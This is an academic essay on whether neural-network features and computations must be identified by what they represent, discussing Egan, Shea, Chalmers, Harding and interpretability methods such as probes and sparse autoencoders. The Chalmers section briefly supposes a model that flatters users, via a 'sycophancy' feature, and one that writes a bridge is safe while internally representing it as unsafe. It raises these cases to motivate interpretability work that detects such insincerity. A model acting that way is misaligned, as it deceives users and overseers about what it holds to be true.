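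In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) tried to define what makes an explanation of a mechanism correct. They studied a network that judges whether a logical formula with up to five true-or-false variables can be true, and concluded that its first layer parses the formula and its second tries assignments of true and false. On their definition, an explanation is correct if each of its steps matches a step in the network, and if replacing a network step, or everything up to that step, with the matching part of the explanation almost never changes the output. This replacement test catches small errors that build up from one step to the next. They also require the explanation to be in terms people can interpret, but leave this requirement informal because it depends on the subject and the reader.

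Gauderis and colleagues go further by using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. They call the diagram of a network's parts and connections its "syntax", and the function that each part computes its "semantics". In the logic circuit for the four-input task, the syntax is the wiring of the three gates, and the semantics is the comparison that each gate makes. Neither depends on what the inputs stand for, so both belong to the causal structure, and the distinction is not between form and content.

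A third ingredient is human-readable terms, which an explanation assigns to the parts of the diagram. The explanation must agree with what we would say about each part from its behaviour alone. It is faithful if someone could use it to reconstruct each part's function within a chosen margin of error. Calling a part "a mathematical function" would be true but not faithful, because no one could reconstruct the function from that description. Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest faithful explanation.

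How short an explanation is depends on the reader's vocabulary, so measuring it directly would require people's judgements. They instead measure the diagram and its functions, and derive a condition under which a shorter diagram guarantees a more concise explanation for people. "Checks whether its two inputs are equal" and "checks whether the two faces match" satisfy the definition of a faithful explanation equally well, if the reader knows how faces are coded as inputs. Only the first description can be reused for arrows, but the reader can learn from the second what the check is for.

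## The case for identifying features by what they represent

People often ask questions that already mention what a system represents, such as how a child can tell that two faces match, or why a classifier labelled a horse as a dog. Several philosophers argue that answering these questions properly requires mentioning content. A description that leaves content out, and so fits faces and arrows equally well, is still useful to someone who wants to reuse it.

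### Questions about how things look

Much of psychology tries to explain why things look or sound a certain way to people. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected in 1994, in a passage Egan quotes in *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness*, that if computation is non-semantic, there seems to be "a massive mismatch between means and ends" in psychology. Psychologists would be trying to explain states with content, such as seeing a surface as curved, through operations on items identified without reference to content.

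Peacocke (1999), in *Computation as Involving Content*, argued that only explanations that involve content can answer certain "how" questions and support counterfactuals about content. For example, a grey disc that is lighter at the top than at the bottom tends to look like a bump, because the visual system treats light as coming from above. If the system had treated light as coming from below, the disc would have looked like a dent. A formal description could also cover this case by stating that a different internal state would have led to a different later one, but someone who knew only that would not know that the change turns a bump into a dent.

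An opponent can split the explanation into a formal account of how one state led to the next and a separate statement of what the last state represents. This explains why people see a bump, but only by mentioning content. Content is also hard to confine to the last step, because the earlier state helps explain why people see a bump only if we know that it represents the direction of the light.

Burge's observations about perceptual psychology point the same way. If successful models identify visual states by the shapes, sizes and colours they represent, we have some reason to think that these contents help to make a visual computation the one it is. (Shagrir reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that one system can implement several syntactic structures at once.)

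### Rescorla's reading of Turing machines

The idea that computers work on meaningless shapes owes a lot to Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a device that reads, writes and erases symbols by following a fixed table of instructions. One table might include these two:

- In state 1, on reading W, go to state 2.
- In state 1, on reading J, go to state 3.

Suppose state 2 leads a person to the sink and state 3 leads them to the refrigerator. The fact that the instructions don't mention water or orange juice doesn't show that W and J are bare shapes.

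Rescorla argues in *From Ockham to Turing* that this does not follow. He explains in the 3:16 AM interview that the definition of a Turing machine requires symbols but leaves open what they are. We could decide that a memory location contains W if it holds a mark of a certain shape. We could also decide that it contains W if it holds a mental representation of water. The table is the same either way. On the second choice, the machine's rules never mention meaning, but its symbols have their meanings essentially, so a symbol for XYZ would not be a W. Rescorla calls such symbols "semantically permeated", and he notes that Burge and Peacocke treat computation in a somewhat similar way.

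If Rescorla is right, Chalmers can't support a non-semantic account of computation just by pointing out that Turing defined his machines without mentioning meaning. The definition is neutral, so it gives no reason to prefer symbols with meaning either. Rescorla's reasons come from what scientists use computation to explain. A Turing machine manipulates symbols that represent numbers, not the numbers themselves, so anyone who describes it as adding numbers has already treated its symbols as meaningful. A robot that finds its way around a building works on symbols for possible layouts, and Rescorla thinks we can't fully understand its computations without knowing what those symbols represent. He suggests that a formal description may be better for some cases in which insects keep track of their position from their own movements.

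Rescorla's chapter sets neural networks aside. His argument does not carry over to single activations, because a network's equations specify that an activation is a number, while the definition of a Turing machine leaves open what W is. The argument applies better at the level of the algorithm, because the logic circuit for the four-input task specifies what C must be when B₂ is 1, but not what it takes for B₂ to be 1. In the earlier dictionary, B₂ is 1 when h₃ equals h₄. A follower of Rescorla could instead say that B₂ is 1 when the network represents the two faces as having the same expression, and the circuit would not change. But this answer is empty without an account of when a network represents something.

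### Shea on success and failure

According to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, representations are internal states that relate to the world in ways a system can use, such as by correlating with it. These relations, and the states' interactions with one another, help the system perform a task that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. The content of the states then explains the system's success and failure. It tends to succeed when they represent the world correctly, and misrepresentation can explain why it fails.

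The reference to a task is meant to solve a problem that Fodor raised for simpler theories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it with a state that dogs normally trigger but that a horse in poor light sometimes triggers too. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and it can never be wrong. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Suppose the state belongs to a phone app that finds pictures of dogs. Its correlation with dogs, not with badly lit horses, explains why training kept the weights that produce it and why the app usually works. So the state represents dogs, and it is in error when a horse triggers it.

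Earlier theories of this type relied on evolutionary history, which artificial networks lack. They also had trouble with Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no history, so his states would have no content, even though they work exactly like ours. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no content at first, but holds that they would acquire it once he had interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. Trained networks can therefore have content too. Oddly, the account also implies that if a file of random numbers happened to match the app's weights, its states would represent nothing at first, even though it would sort photographs just as well. Shea could reply that the file would not yet have a task to succeed or fail at.

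Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, uses content to distinguish two styles of computation. He calls a step "faithful" to content if true inputs guarantee true outputs or at least make them likely. The inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is *non-content-specific*, because the same procedure works equally well for any other subject. A *content-specific* step is faithful only because of the particular contents of its input and output. For example, an image classifier might map one region of its input space to the output "train" and another to "cherry". The first mapping is faithful only because images in that region tend to show trains and the output means "train".

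Shea argues that the steps between layers in a basic deep network are typically content-specific. His claim concerns patterns of activation across a whole layer, which training shapes to suit the task. It would be false of single units, because each computes the same kind of weighted sum whatever the input shows. The claim also does not cover every network, since some systems have an added memory and compare any two stored patterns by one general procedure, and a network can learn general procedures itself.

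If Shea is right, logic is a misleading guide to networks because it suggests that particular meanings don't matter. The rule that leads from P and P → Q to Q preserves truth whatever P and Q mean, but the classifier's success depends on what its labels mean. If we swapped the meanings of "train" and "cherry", it would run exactly as before but get nearly all pictures of trains and cherries wrong. So we have to mention trains and cherries to explain why its steps suit its task.

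The four-input network is a poor example of this because it compares two inputs in the same way whether they represent faces or arrows. Its steps are closer to the inference about Abe. Semantic content may therefore seem less necessary there than it would in a network that recognises trains.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns conditions that philosophers widely accept into tests that researchers can run. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

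1. *Information:* the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use:* the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation:* the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She offers these as building blocks rather than a strict definition, because theories of representation fill in the details differently. She defines a task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Geiger and colleagues apply the criteria to the four-input task, where h₃ and h₄ together should represent whether the two faces have the same expression.

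Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the property:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about property Z before we see the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the faces match half the time, so the uncertainty about whether they match is 1 bit. h₃ and h₄ are both 0 when the faces match, and one of them is 1 when they don't. The pair therefore removes all the uncertainty and carries 1 bit of information. h₃ alone carries only about 0.31 bits, because it is 0 for matching faces and also for one of the two kinds of mismatch.

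In a large network, we can't directly calculate how much information the activations carry about a property. Researchers instead train a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new inputs, the activations must carry at least a certain amount of information about it.

To test whether the network uses the information, we remove it, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the outputs get worse. We remove it by fixing the sum h₃ + h₄ at 0.5, halfway between its values for matching and different faces. The network's final sum then becomes |a − 0.5| − 0.99(a + 0.5), where a is still the difference between the first two inputs.

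| Inputs | Correct answer | Final sum with h₃ + h₄ fixed at 0.5 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs the same | match | 0.005 | no match |
| Only the first pair differs | no match | −0.985 | match |
| Only the second pair differs | no match | 0.005 | no match |
| Both pairs differ | match | −0.985 | match |

With the information removed, the network is right on eight of the sixteen inputs, no better than guessing, so h₃ and h₄ pass the test.

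Real networks are harder to test because nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the information. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Ideally, an intervention would make every plausible probe's predictions about the chosen property less certain without changing any probe's predictions about other properties. She expects experimenters to approximate this, for example by training several probes for each property.

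To illustrate misrepresentation, suppose both faces are smiling, so that the last two inputs are 1, and we force h₃ to 1. The network then treats the faces as different and, on the input (1, 1, 1, 1), wrongly gives "no match". Harding's test instead starts from a mistake, changes the activations to match the facts, and checks whether the output improves. Here, setting h₃ back to 0 restores the right answer.

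Harding illustrates the test with a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suspect that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the suspicion is correct, changing the relevant activations so that probes label "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Causal tests can't determine by themselves what counts as a mistake. Suppose a shadow makes one of two smiling faces look like it is frowning, so the last two inputs are 1 and 0, and h₃ is 1. h₃ and h₄ are wrong if they represent whether the faces match, but accurate if they represent only whether the two inputs match, because the inputs differ. Every intervention on the network has the same result under both interpretations. To choose between them, we need to know whether the task is to judge faces or to compare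 inputs. Even that may not be enough, since, as Harding notes, an uncooperative environment can't produce a misrepresentation on some theories of content.

The other two criteria depend less on a standard of correctness. We can show by intervention alone that the output depends on h₃ + h₄, although we need the right answers to know that removing the information made the output worse. Probes require labels for the property, but we can train them without knowing what the network is supposed to do.

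Geiger and colleagues raise a further difficulty about error. A network might follow the logic circuit but treat one pair of different items as the same. We could describe it as comparing items and making one mistake, or as perfectly following a slightly different algorithm with the exception built in. The second description is causally more accurate, but it doesn't count the odd response as an error. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the first. The larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm might predict future behaviour better. The first reason concerns causes, so a standard of correctness need not come from an outside observer. But we won't find that standard by studying a network with fixed weights in isolation.

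Some researchers would drop the third criterion, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, and that tying the criteria to one task makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for studying beliefs, and instead requires accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. Dropping misrepresentation simplifies the tests, but Harding included it to explain why models fail, and information and use can't explain that without a notion of error.

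### How features get their names

Researchers already use versions of the first two criteria to name features. When they use a probe, they choose the feature's label in advance. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play Othello. One of their probes could detect from the activations whether there was a black tile on square e4. Activations can carry information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the pattern for a black tile into the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white tile, which is evidence that it used the information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with philosophical theories on which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire.

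Probes work well for Othello because the rules determine which tiles are on the board. Labeling training examples for a probe is much harder when the truth is unclear. A probe can also find only what somebody thought to look for.

A *sparse autoencoder* finds features before researchers name them. It is a network that learns to reproduce another network's activations after passing them through a very wide middle layer, where most units must be 0 at any time. The largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million units in this layer, with only about 100 active at once. The training uses no information about what the units represent. Researchers name each unit by examining the text and images that activate it.

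The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, identify three kinds of evidence for its name:

- *Sensitivity:* it is active for descriptions of the bridge in many languages, and for pictures of it.
- *Specificity:* it reaches its strongest activations only for this bridge.
- *Causal effect:* when the researchers amplified it, the model kept returning to the bridge. Asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered with the bridge itself.

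Sensitivity and specificity concern information, and the last item concerns use. But other bridges also activate the feature weakly, which brings back the disjunction problem. These responses might be mistakes, or the feature might stand for something broader, such as bridges that resemble this one. Williams and colleagues raise this type of question about what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things, and suggest that philosophical theories of content can help researchers design tests for it.

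A name can also mislead about what kind of thing a feature is. Chalmers discusses a feature called "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. People can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. The feature might therefore be part of what makes the model flatter people, without representing flattery at all. (Whether researchers' labels are accurate in general is a separate empirical matter.)

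### Whether a model believes what it says

Chalmers argues that identifying concepts is not enough to understand what an AI system is doing. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He therefore wants researchers to identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to each, because it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has started or aims to start one. He calls this project *propositional interpretability*.

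Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A chess program's log might record that it has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and so adopts that move as a goal. In early 2025, Chalmers found that no existing method could do this broadly and reliably. Ordinary probes need separate training for each proposition. Sparse autoencoders produce an open-ended list, but mostly of concepts rather than whole propositions. He regarded work by Feng and colleagues as a promising step because their probes first identify names and countries and then match them, as in "Greg lives in Italy". Models that write out their reasoning produce whole propositions, but this text is often a poor guide to their internal processes.

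When researchers ask whether a model believes what it says, they end up referring to what its activations represent. Suppose a model writes that a bridge is safe, while some pattern of its activations represents the bridge as unsafe. Causal tests can show whether one influences the other, but the two conflict only because of what they mean. We can't state the suspicion that the model is insincere unless both have content we can compare.

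Chalmers includes states that play roles similar to those of beliefs and goals but don't require a mind, so his account can apply to AI systems even if they have no minds and believe nothing. Even a thermostat, in this sense, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. He accepts that an algorithmic description could in principle predict everything a system does, often more accurately than an explanation that uses these states. But he thinks it would be hard for people to follow, would miss generalisations, and would not show *why* the system acted as it did. This is consistent with his earlier account, which leaves content out only of the definition of computation.

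### Content outside the network

One objection to this is that wide content isn't inside the network, so it can't affect what the network does. In *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, Schweizer argues that content is extrinsic to computation, and that anyone who thinks the mind is computational therefore has strong grounds for rejecting representational theories of it.

One answer is that a network's success, like its content, depends partly on things outside the network. Nobody can tell from a map alone whether it will get a walker to the next village, because that also depends on where the village is. Similarly, the lake detector from Earth is right on Earth but wrong on the other planet. An explanation of its success therefore has to mention its surroundings, but this doesn't require content to affect the activations.

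The surroundings also influence the weights through training. In the earlier example, the first lake raised the detector's weight from 1 to 1.1. If the engineers had wanted to detect sand, the correct answer for the same lake would have been 0, so the output of 0.5 would have been too high and the weight would have fallen:

new w = 1 + (0.4 × −0.5 × 0.5) = 0.9

The engineers' choice of what the output should stand for therefore affected the weight. Replacing water with XYZ did not affect it, because the correct answers were the same numbers. Wide content can thus be connected with a causal difference in one comparison but not in another. Schweizer could still reply that the labels caused the whole difference, with no separate contribution from the output's content.

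Rescorla's interview suggests a way to decide when content makes a causal difference. If only outside observers give a computer's states their meaning, they can change that meaning without affecting the computation, so it is causally irrelevant. This is true of the four-input network, whose inputs we can reinterpret as arrows. But Rescorla holds that when a system helps to generate its own meanings, as people do, changing what a state means can require changing the state itself. Trained networks seem to fall in between. If training helps to fix what a classifier's states represent, we can't turn "dog" features into "cat" features by renaming them, and retraining the network to detect cats would change its weights. Yet people chose the training labels, so the meanings are not entirely the network's own.

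Chalmers offers some practical ways around the problem. Researchers can use facts about a system's environment to help interpret it. Where they don't know those facts, they can rely on narrow content, or on a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks they lose little by doing this when predicting what a system will do next. They still have to check what the liquid is to find out whether the system is right.

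## The view that content helps the reader but is not part of the theory

Many questions in psychology are about content, such as how people see where things are. The philosopher Frances Egan accepts this but denies that content has to be part of the answer. On her view, the core of a scientific explanation of such an ability is the *computational theory proper*, which specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and which facts about its normal surroundings make the result useful. Scientists usually add an *intentional gloss*, an informal description of what the mechanism's states represent, to help readers see that the theory answers the question they began with.

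### Two kinds of content in one subtraction

One of Egan's examples is a theory of reaching by the neuroscientists Shadmehr and Wise. On this theory, the brain works out where the hand is from the angles of the joints and signals from the muscles. It then subtracts the hand's position from the target's, and converts the difference into changes in the joint angles. If we simplify to positions on a flat grid, with the hand at (2, 1) and a cup at (5, 5), the subtraction is

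(5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4)

Egan assigns the mechanism two kinds of content. Its *mathematical content* is that the inputs represent the vectors (5, 5) and (2, 1) and the output represents their difference. Its *cognitive content* is that the inputs represent where the cup and the hand are, and the output represents the movement that would bring them together. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure are relative to his home port could do the same subtraction to plot a course. The mathematical content would be the same, but the cognitive content would be about the ship and the treasure.

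Only the mathematical content belongs to the theory proper, but subtraction alone doesn't explain how anyone picks up a cup. The theorist must add that, in normal surroundings, the input states vary with the positions of the hand and the cup. Egan calls such facts the "ecological component" of the theory in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book. We can state these facts without saying that anything represents anything, and she thinks they are enough, together with the computational facts, to explain why people usually succeed.

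The wording of the gloss depends on the audience. Egan imagines a visual mechanism that tracks the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate tracks shadows and helps its owner see just as well. A textbook author who wants to sell one edition on both planets writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there wanted to know how they see the things around them, and the new word makes this harder to follow. The mathematics is the same whichever word the book uses, so the only reason to prefer "edge" to "edgedow" is that it suits the readers' interests.

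Egan allows for misrepresentation, but only relative to a task. In poor light, the mechanism on Earth may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It has still computed its usual function correctly. We call the response a mistake because we are trying to explain how people see objects.

### The four-input network with and without its gloss

Egan's distinction divides an account of the four-input network as follows:

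| Part of the account | For the four-input network |
|---|---|
| Mathematical function | The size of a − b, minus 0.99(a + b), with negative results set to 0 |
| Algorithm | Compare each pair, then compare the two results |
| Facts about the setting | The last two inputs are equal when the two faces have the same expression |
| Gloss | h₃ and h₄ represent whether the faces match |

If the last two inputs coded arrows, only the last two rows would change.

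Artificial networks raise a difficulty for this view that reaching does not. A hand that closes on a cup has succeeded whatever anyone thinks about it, but a classifier or chatbot often succeeds only if its output is true. We can't describe that success without saying what the output means. Egan accepts that theorists use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but she told one reader of her summary that "it doesn't follow that the explanation given by the theory is intentional". That seems right for the hidden states, since people's conventions can give the output its meaning, though the description of what the network does still includes some content.

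### How the view differs from Stich's and Shea's

Stich wanted a scientific psychology to do without the contents of beliefs and desires. Egan also leaves content about the world out of the theory proper, and in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* she calls it "theoretically optional". But she thinks theorists need it to connect their mathematics with the ability they set out to explain. The linguist Noam Chomsky regards "representing an edge" as loose talk with no place in the science. Egan objects that without such content, readers would struggle to see how computing a certain function amounts to seeing.

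Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that this position risks collapsing into one of its rivals when challenged. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that views of this type either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism. They have a point about completeness. If the theory proper is sufficient, as Egan says, then she and Stich agree that a complete explanation need not mention worldly content, though they still differ over whether scientists should keep using it.

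Shea disagrees with both, because he thinks causal facts determine what a state represents. Egan objects that too many things correlate with any one state. When a frog snaps at a fly, its internal state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. She suggests that a theorist might choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

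Shea, in replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, answers with the case of a rat in a maze. A cell in the rat's brain is active at a certain location, where there also happens to be a black dot on the floor. The rat sets off from there and finds food, which reinforces the behaviour. The route led to food because of the rat's location, not the dot, so the cell represents the location regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Likewise, a fly's being black doesn't help the frog survive. Shea admits that some indeterminacy remains, for example between "fly" and "flying nutritious object".

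Shea's rule determines whether the cell represents the location or the dot regardless of anyone's interests, but it is less clear that everyone has to use the rule. Someone who wants to predict when the cell will fire might do better with a description of the landmarks visible from the location, which Shea's rule excludes from the cell's content.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered another way to take content seriously without looking for it in a particular mechanism. He treated beliefs and desires as "real patterns", real because they help us predict what a system will do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, apply this idea to grammar in language models. They note that people believe things they have never thought about, for example that the moon is not made of cheese, so there may be nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief.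 They conclude that a pattern can be "genuinely explanatory, not just a convenient fiction", even if it matches no single mechanism. Egan locates what is real in the mechanism and its surroundings and treats content as a way of describing them, whereas on Dennett's approach a description in terms of content captures something real if it predicts well.

### Feature labels as tools

Egan writes mainly about brains, but her answer about the frog can be extended to feature labels. The dog-finding app has an internal state that a horse in poor light sometimes triggers. Someone who wants to know why the app usually works can label the state "dog". An engineer who wants to predict which photographs will trigger it does better with "dog, or horse in poor light". On this view, once we know what triggers the state, how training produced it and what it does to the output, there is no further fact about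 which label gives its meaning.

That doesn't make every label acceptable. "Cat" would serve neither purpose, because the state doesn't correlate with cats. A label can also work for one purpose and fail for another, so researchers should test it for the purpose they have in mind. The same approach simplifies Chalmers's question about whether the "sycophancy" feature represents flattery or only helps to cause it. Researchers can measure what activates the feature and what happens when they amplify it. If Egan is right, no further fact determines which description is correct, and they can choose the one that suits their purpose.

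For Egan, states are accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. So if a model writes that a bridge is safe but seems to represent it as unsafe, the conflict between what it writes and what it represents also depends on a gloss. Someone who thinks the model either is or isn't insincere, regardless of the investigator's purpose, will find this unsatisfying.

Mace and Roskies object in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that scientists need content to find vehicles. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with, for instance, a feature of a stimulus, provisionally treat the signal as representing that feature, and then revise their ideas about both. They may decide, for example, that the vehicle is a whole population of cells rather than one cell. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the stimulus feature helps to determine content but is not itself content.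 Even if scientists use a provisional label to find a vehicle, the finished theory need not include that label.

Interpretability research gives her some support, because sparse autoencoders find features without labels. Researchers do rely on labels when they judge an autoencoder by how easily they can name its features. Even so, they can measure a network's activations and weights from the start, which makes vehicles easier to find in a network than in a brain.

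### Whether mathematical content is already meaning

Egan's theory proper includes mathematical content, so it may not be free of meaning. Facchin (2022), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that this content fails two standard tests for theories of content because it is not determinate and lacks a naturalistic basis. Egan excludes worldly content on similar grounds. She concedes that the usual naturalistic theories can't explain mathematical content. Those theories appeal to causes or evolutionary functions, and numbers don't cause anything.

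Shagrir gives an example of the first problem in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. A component outputs a low voltage when both its inputs are low, and a high voltage otherwise. It is an OR gate if high voltage stands for "true", but an AND gate if low voltage does, because its output is then "true" only when both inputs are. The four-input network has a similar ambiguity. If a 1 in B₁, B₂ and C stands for difference instead of sameness, the three XNOR gates become XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ.

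Shagrir connects his component to a robot arm in two ways, so that OR explains the arm's movements in one device and AND does in the other. Since the component is the same in both, something outside it must determine which function explains the movements. He suggests that what the voltages represent, such as pressure on one side of the arm's grip, determines this. If so, content about the world helps to determine the mathematical function. He argues that if we refuse to choose between OR and AND, mathematical content becomes a gloss too.

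In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that causal facts are enough to determine which function the component computes. The component's organisation determines how it responds to each voltage, and the relation between the sensors and the voltages is also causal. This is a good answer to the claim that we need worldly content to choose the function. But the component responds to voltages in the same way in both devices. If it computes OR in one and AND in the other, its function depends on what it is connected to, which is hard to reconcile with Egan's claim that a mechanism computes the same function whatever system it belongs to.

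Egan could stop treating mathematical content as content in any serious sense, and she already comes close to doing so. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains Egan's comparison with measurement. We use the number seven to describe an object's mass in grams, but the object has no meaningful relation to the number. Numbers describe the causal organisation of a mechanism in the same way, and Orlandi wonders whether this deserves the name "content" at all. An account of an artificial network would lose little by dropping the name, because the theory proper would still have the network's equations and the facts about its setting, neither of which refers to what the hidden states represent.

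### Why a gloss can guide prediction

Content predicts behaviour well, which might seem odd if it were only a convenience for readers. Orlandi observes that when we say someone believes it is raining, we pick out the state that leads to rain-related behaviour and not one that leads to uncontrollable laughter. The realist's simple explanation is that the person really has a representation of rain.

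Egan can say that a gloss works because it summarises real correlations. Someone who hears that h₃ and h₄ represent whether the faces match can predict what will happen if we replace a smiling face with a frowning one. The same prediction follows from the arithmetic and the way the inputs code faces, but the gloss makes it quicker to reach.

Her comparison with measurement also covers cases in which two glosses work equally well. Just as 212°F and 100°C pick out the same temperature, "there is water" and "there is XYZ" can pick out the same state in the twin lake detectors. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) objects that the two numbers refer to one property, whereas water and XYZ are different substances. But Egan's claim is about the internal state that we use the substances to describe, and that state is 0.95 in the detectors on both planets.

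Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, looks for a case in which scientists can't tell two states apart without content. Chang and Tsao studied face-responsive cells in macaque monkeys, and described each face by 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds the results. If there were only one number of each kind, a face might be (2, 5), and a cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 2 while a cell with weights (0, 1) would respond with 5. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, so only their contents, shape and appearance, distinguish them.

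We could also distinguish them by their weights, as we do with units in an artificial network. Heemskerk replies that the weights look arbitrary until we know which aspect of a face each one correlates with. That is true, but Egan already includes such correlations in the theory proper.

His other argument is a stronger objection to her view. Experimenters can often extract information from brain activity that the brain itself can't use. If a state represents only what later parts of the system can extract from it, the system limits the possible contents, whatever the experimenters want to explain. This would exclude many labels for features in artificial networks, including some that an elaborate probe would support. Orlandi adds that our failure to settle on one exact content doesn't show that a state has none. But the limit on what later parts can extract may still allow several labels.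 For example, it doesn't decide whether h₃ and h₄ in the four-input network represent "matching faces" or "matching inputs".

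## Whether causal structure settles which computation a network performs

Both what a state represents and which computation it belongs to can be ambiguous. If a network has the causal structure of several computations, anyone who wants to explain it without content has to say which one it performs or accept that it performs them all. Philosophers raised this problem about rocks and walls before anyone raised it about neural networks.

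### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988, Putnam argued that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Shagrir). On this view, a rock realizes an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. As the rock warms in the sun, it passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄. If "A" stands for "r₁ or r₃" and "B" for "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through the automaton's sequence A, B, A, B. Searle made a similar claim in 1992 about the wall behind him. He thought it contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program.

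In both cases we write the dictionary after the fact, so it doesn't cover what would have happened otherwise. If a cloud had passed over, the rock would have entered states that aren't in the dictionary. Chalmers's definition excludes the rock because the definition also covers cases that never come up. This is a good answer to Putnam and Searle, but the definition doesn't exclude a system that follows two sets of rules at once.

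### One gate, two computations

Shagrir describes an electronic gate that receives two voltages and emits a third. A voltage is low if it is under 2.5 volts, medium if between 2.5 and 5, and high if above 5. The gate emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low one if both are low, and a medium one otherwise. We can sort these voltages into 0s and 1s in two ways.

| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
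|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column describes an AND gate and the fourth an OR gate. Both descriptions are correct for every combination of voltages, so Chalmers's requirement excludes neither. In Shagrir's other example, letting low voltage stand for "true" turned an OR gate into an AND gate. Here a swap of names isn't enough to turn one description into the other, because they differ in which voltages count as the same input.

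The full device has a second gate that receives the same inputs. If only high voltages count as 1, the two gates together add binary digits, so 1 and 1 give 10. If medium voltages also count as 1, both gates act as OR gates, and the device gives 11 whenever at least one input is 1.

Shagrir builds an argument for content on examples like this:

1. A physical system can implement several formal structures at once.
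2. When we say which computation it performs in a given task, we mean only one of them.
3. So something other than implementation must select that structure.
4. What the system's states represent selects it.

To support the second step, Shagrir imagines that Mary and Paul see depth by the same computation, but that one of Mary's neurons has three stable levels of activity. Her visual system therefore implements an extra structure that Paul's lacks. Vision scientists would still describe the two systems in the same way, because the extra structure has nothing to do with seeing depth. On this view, content determines which structure counts as the computation but is not part of that structure. Shagrir denies that a specific content, such as being green, belongs in a computational description.

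Someone might reply that the gate computes a single function with three values, from which both AND and OR follow. Shagrir answers that two devices that add in the same way perform the same computation, even if only one has the finer structure. He also varies the example so that one structure is in the gates' currents and the other in their temperatures, and there may then be no finer function that covers both. These answers show that we don't classify adding machines by the finer description, but not that this description leaves any of the device's behaviour unexplained.

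A better reply is that the rest of the machine can give us a reason to choose one description. Suppose the gate's output drives a motor that starts at 5 volts. Low and medium voltages then have the same effect, which is a reason to group them and call the gate an AND gate. If the motor started at 2.5 volts, we would have the same kind of reason to call it an OR gate. Piccinini can appeal to such facts without saying what the voltages mean, because his account relies on a system's function. In a neural network, the later layers play the same role as the motor, because they determine which differences between activations affect the output.

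This reply is weaker for the output of the whole system. If the gate sends its voltage to a display and a person reads the result as a digit, the right grouping depends on how people read the display, which Shagrir could fairly call a matter of content.

### Why an unlimited map can find any algorithm

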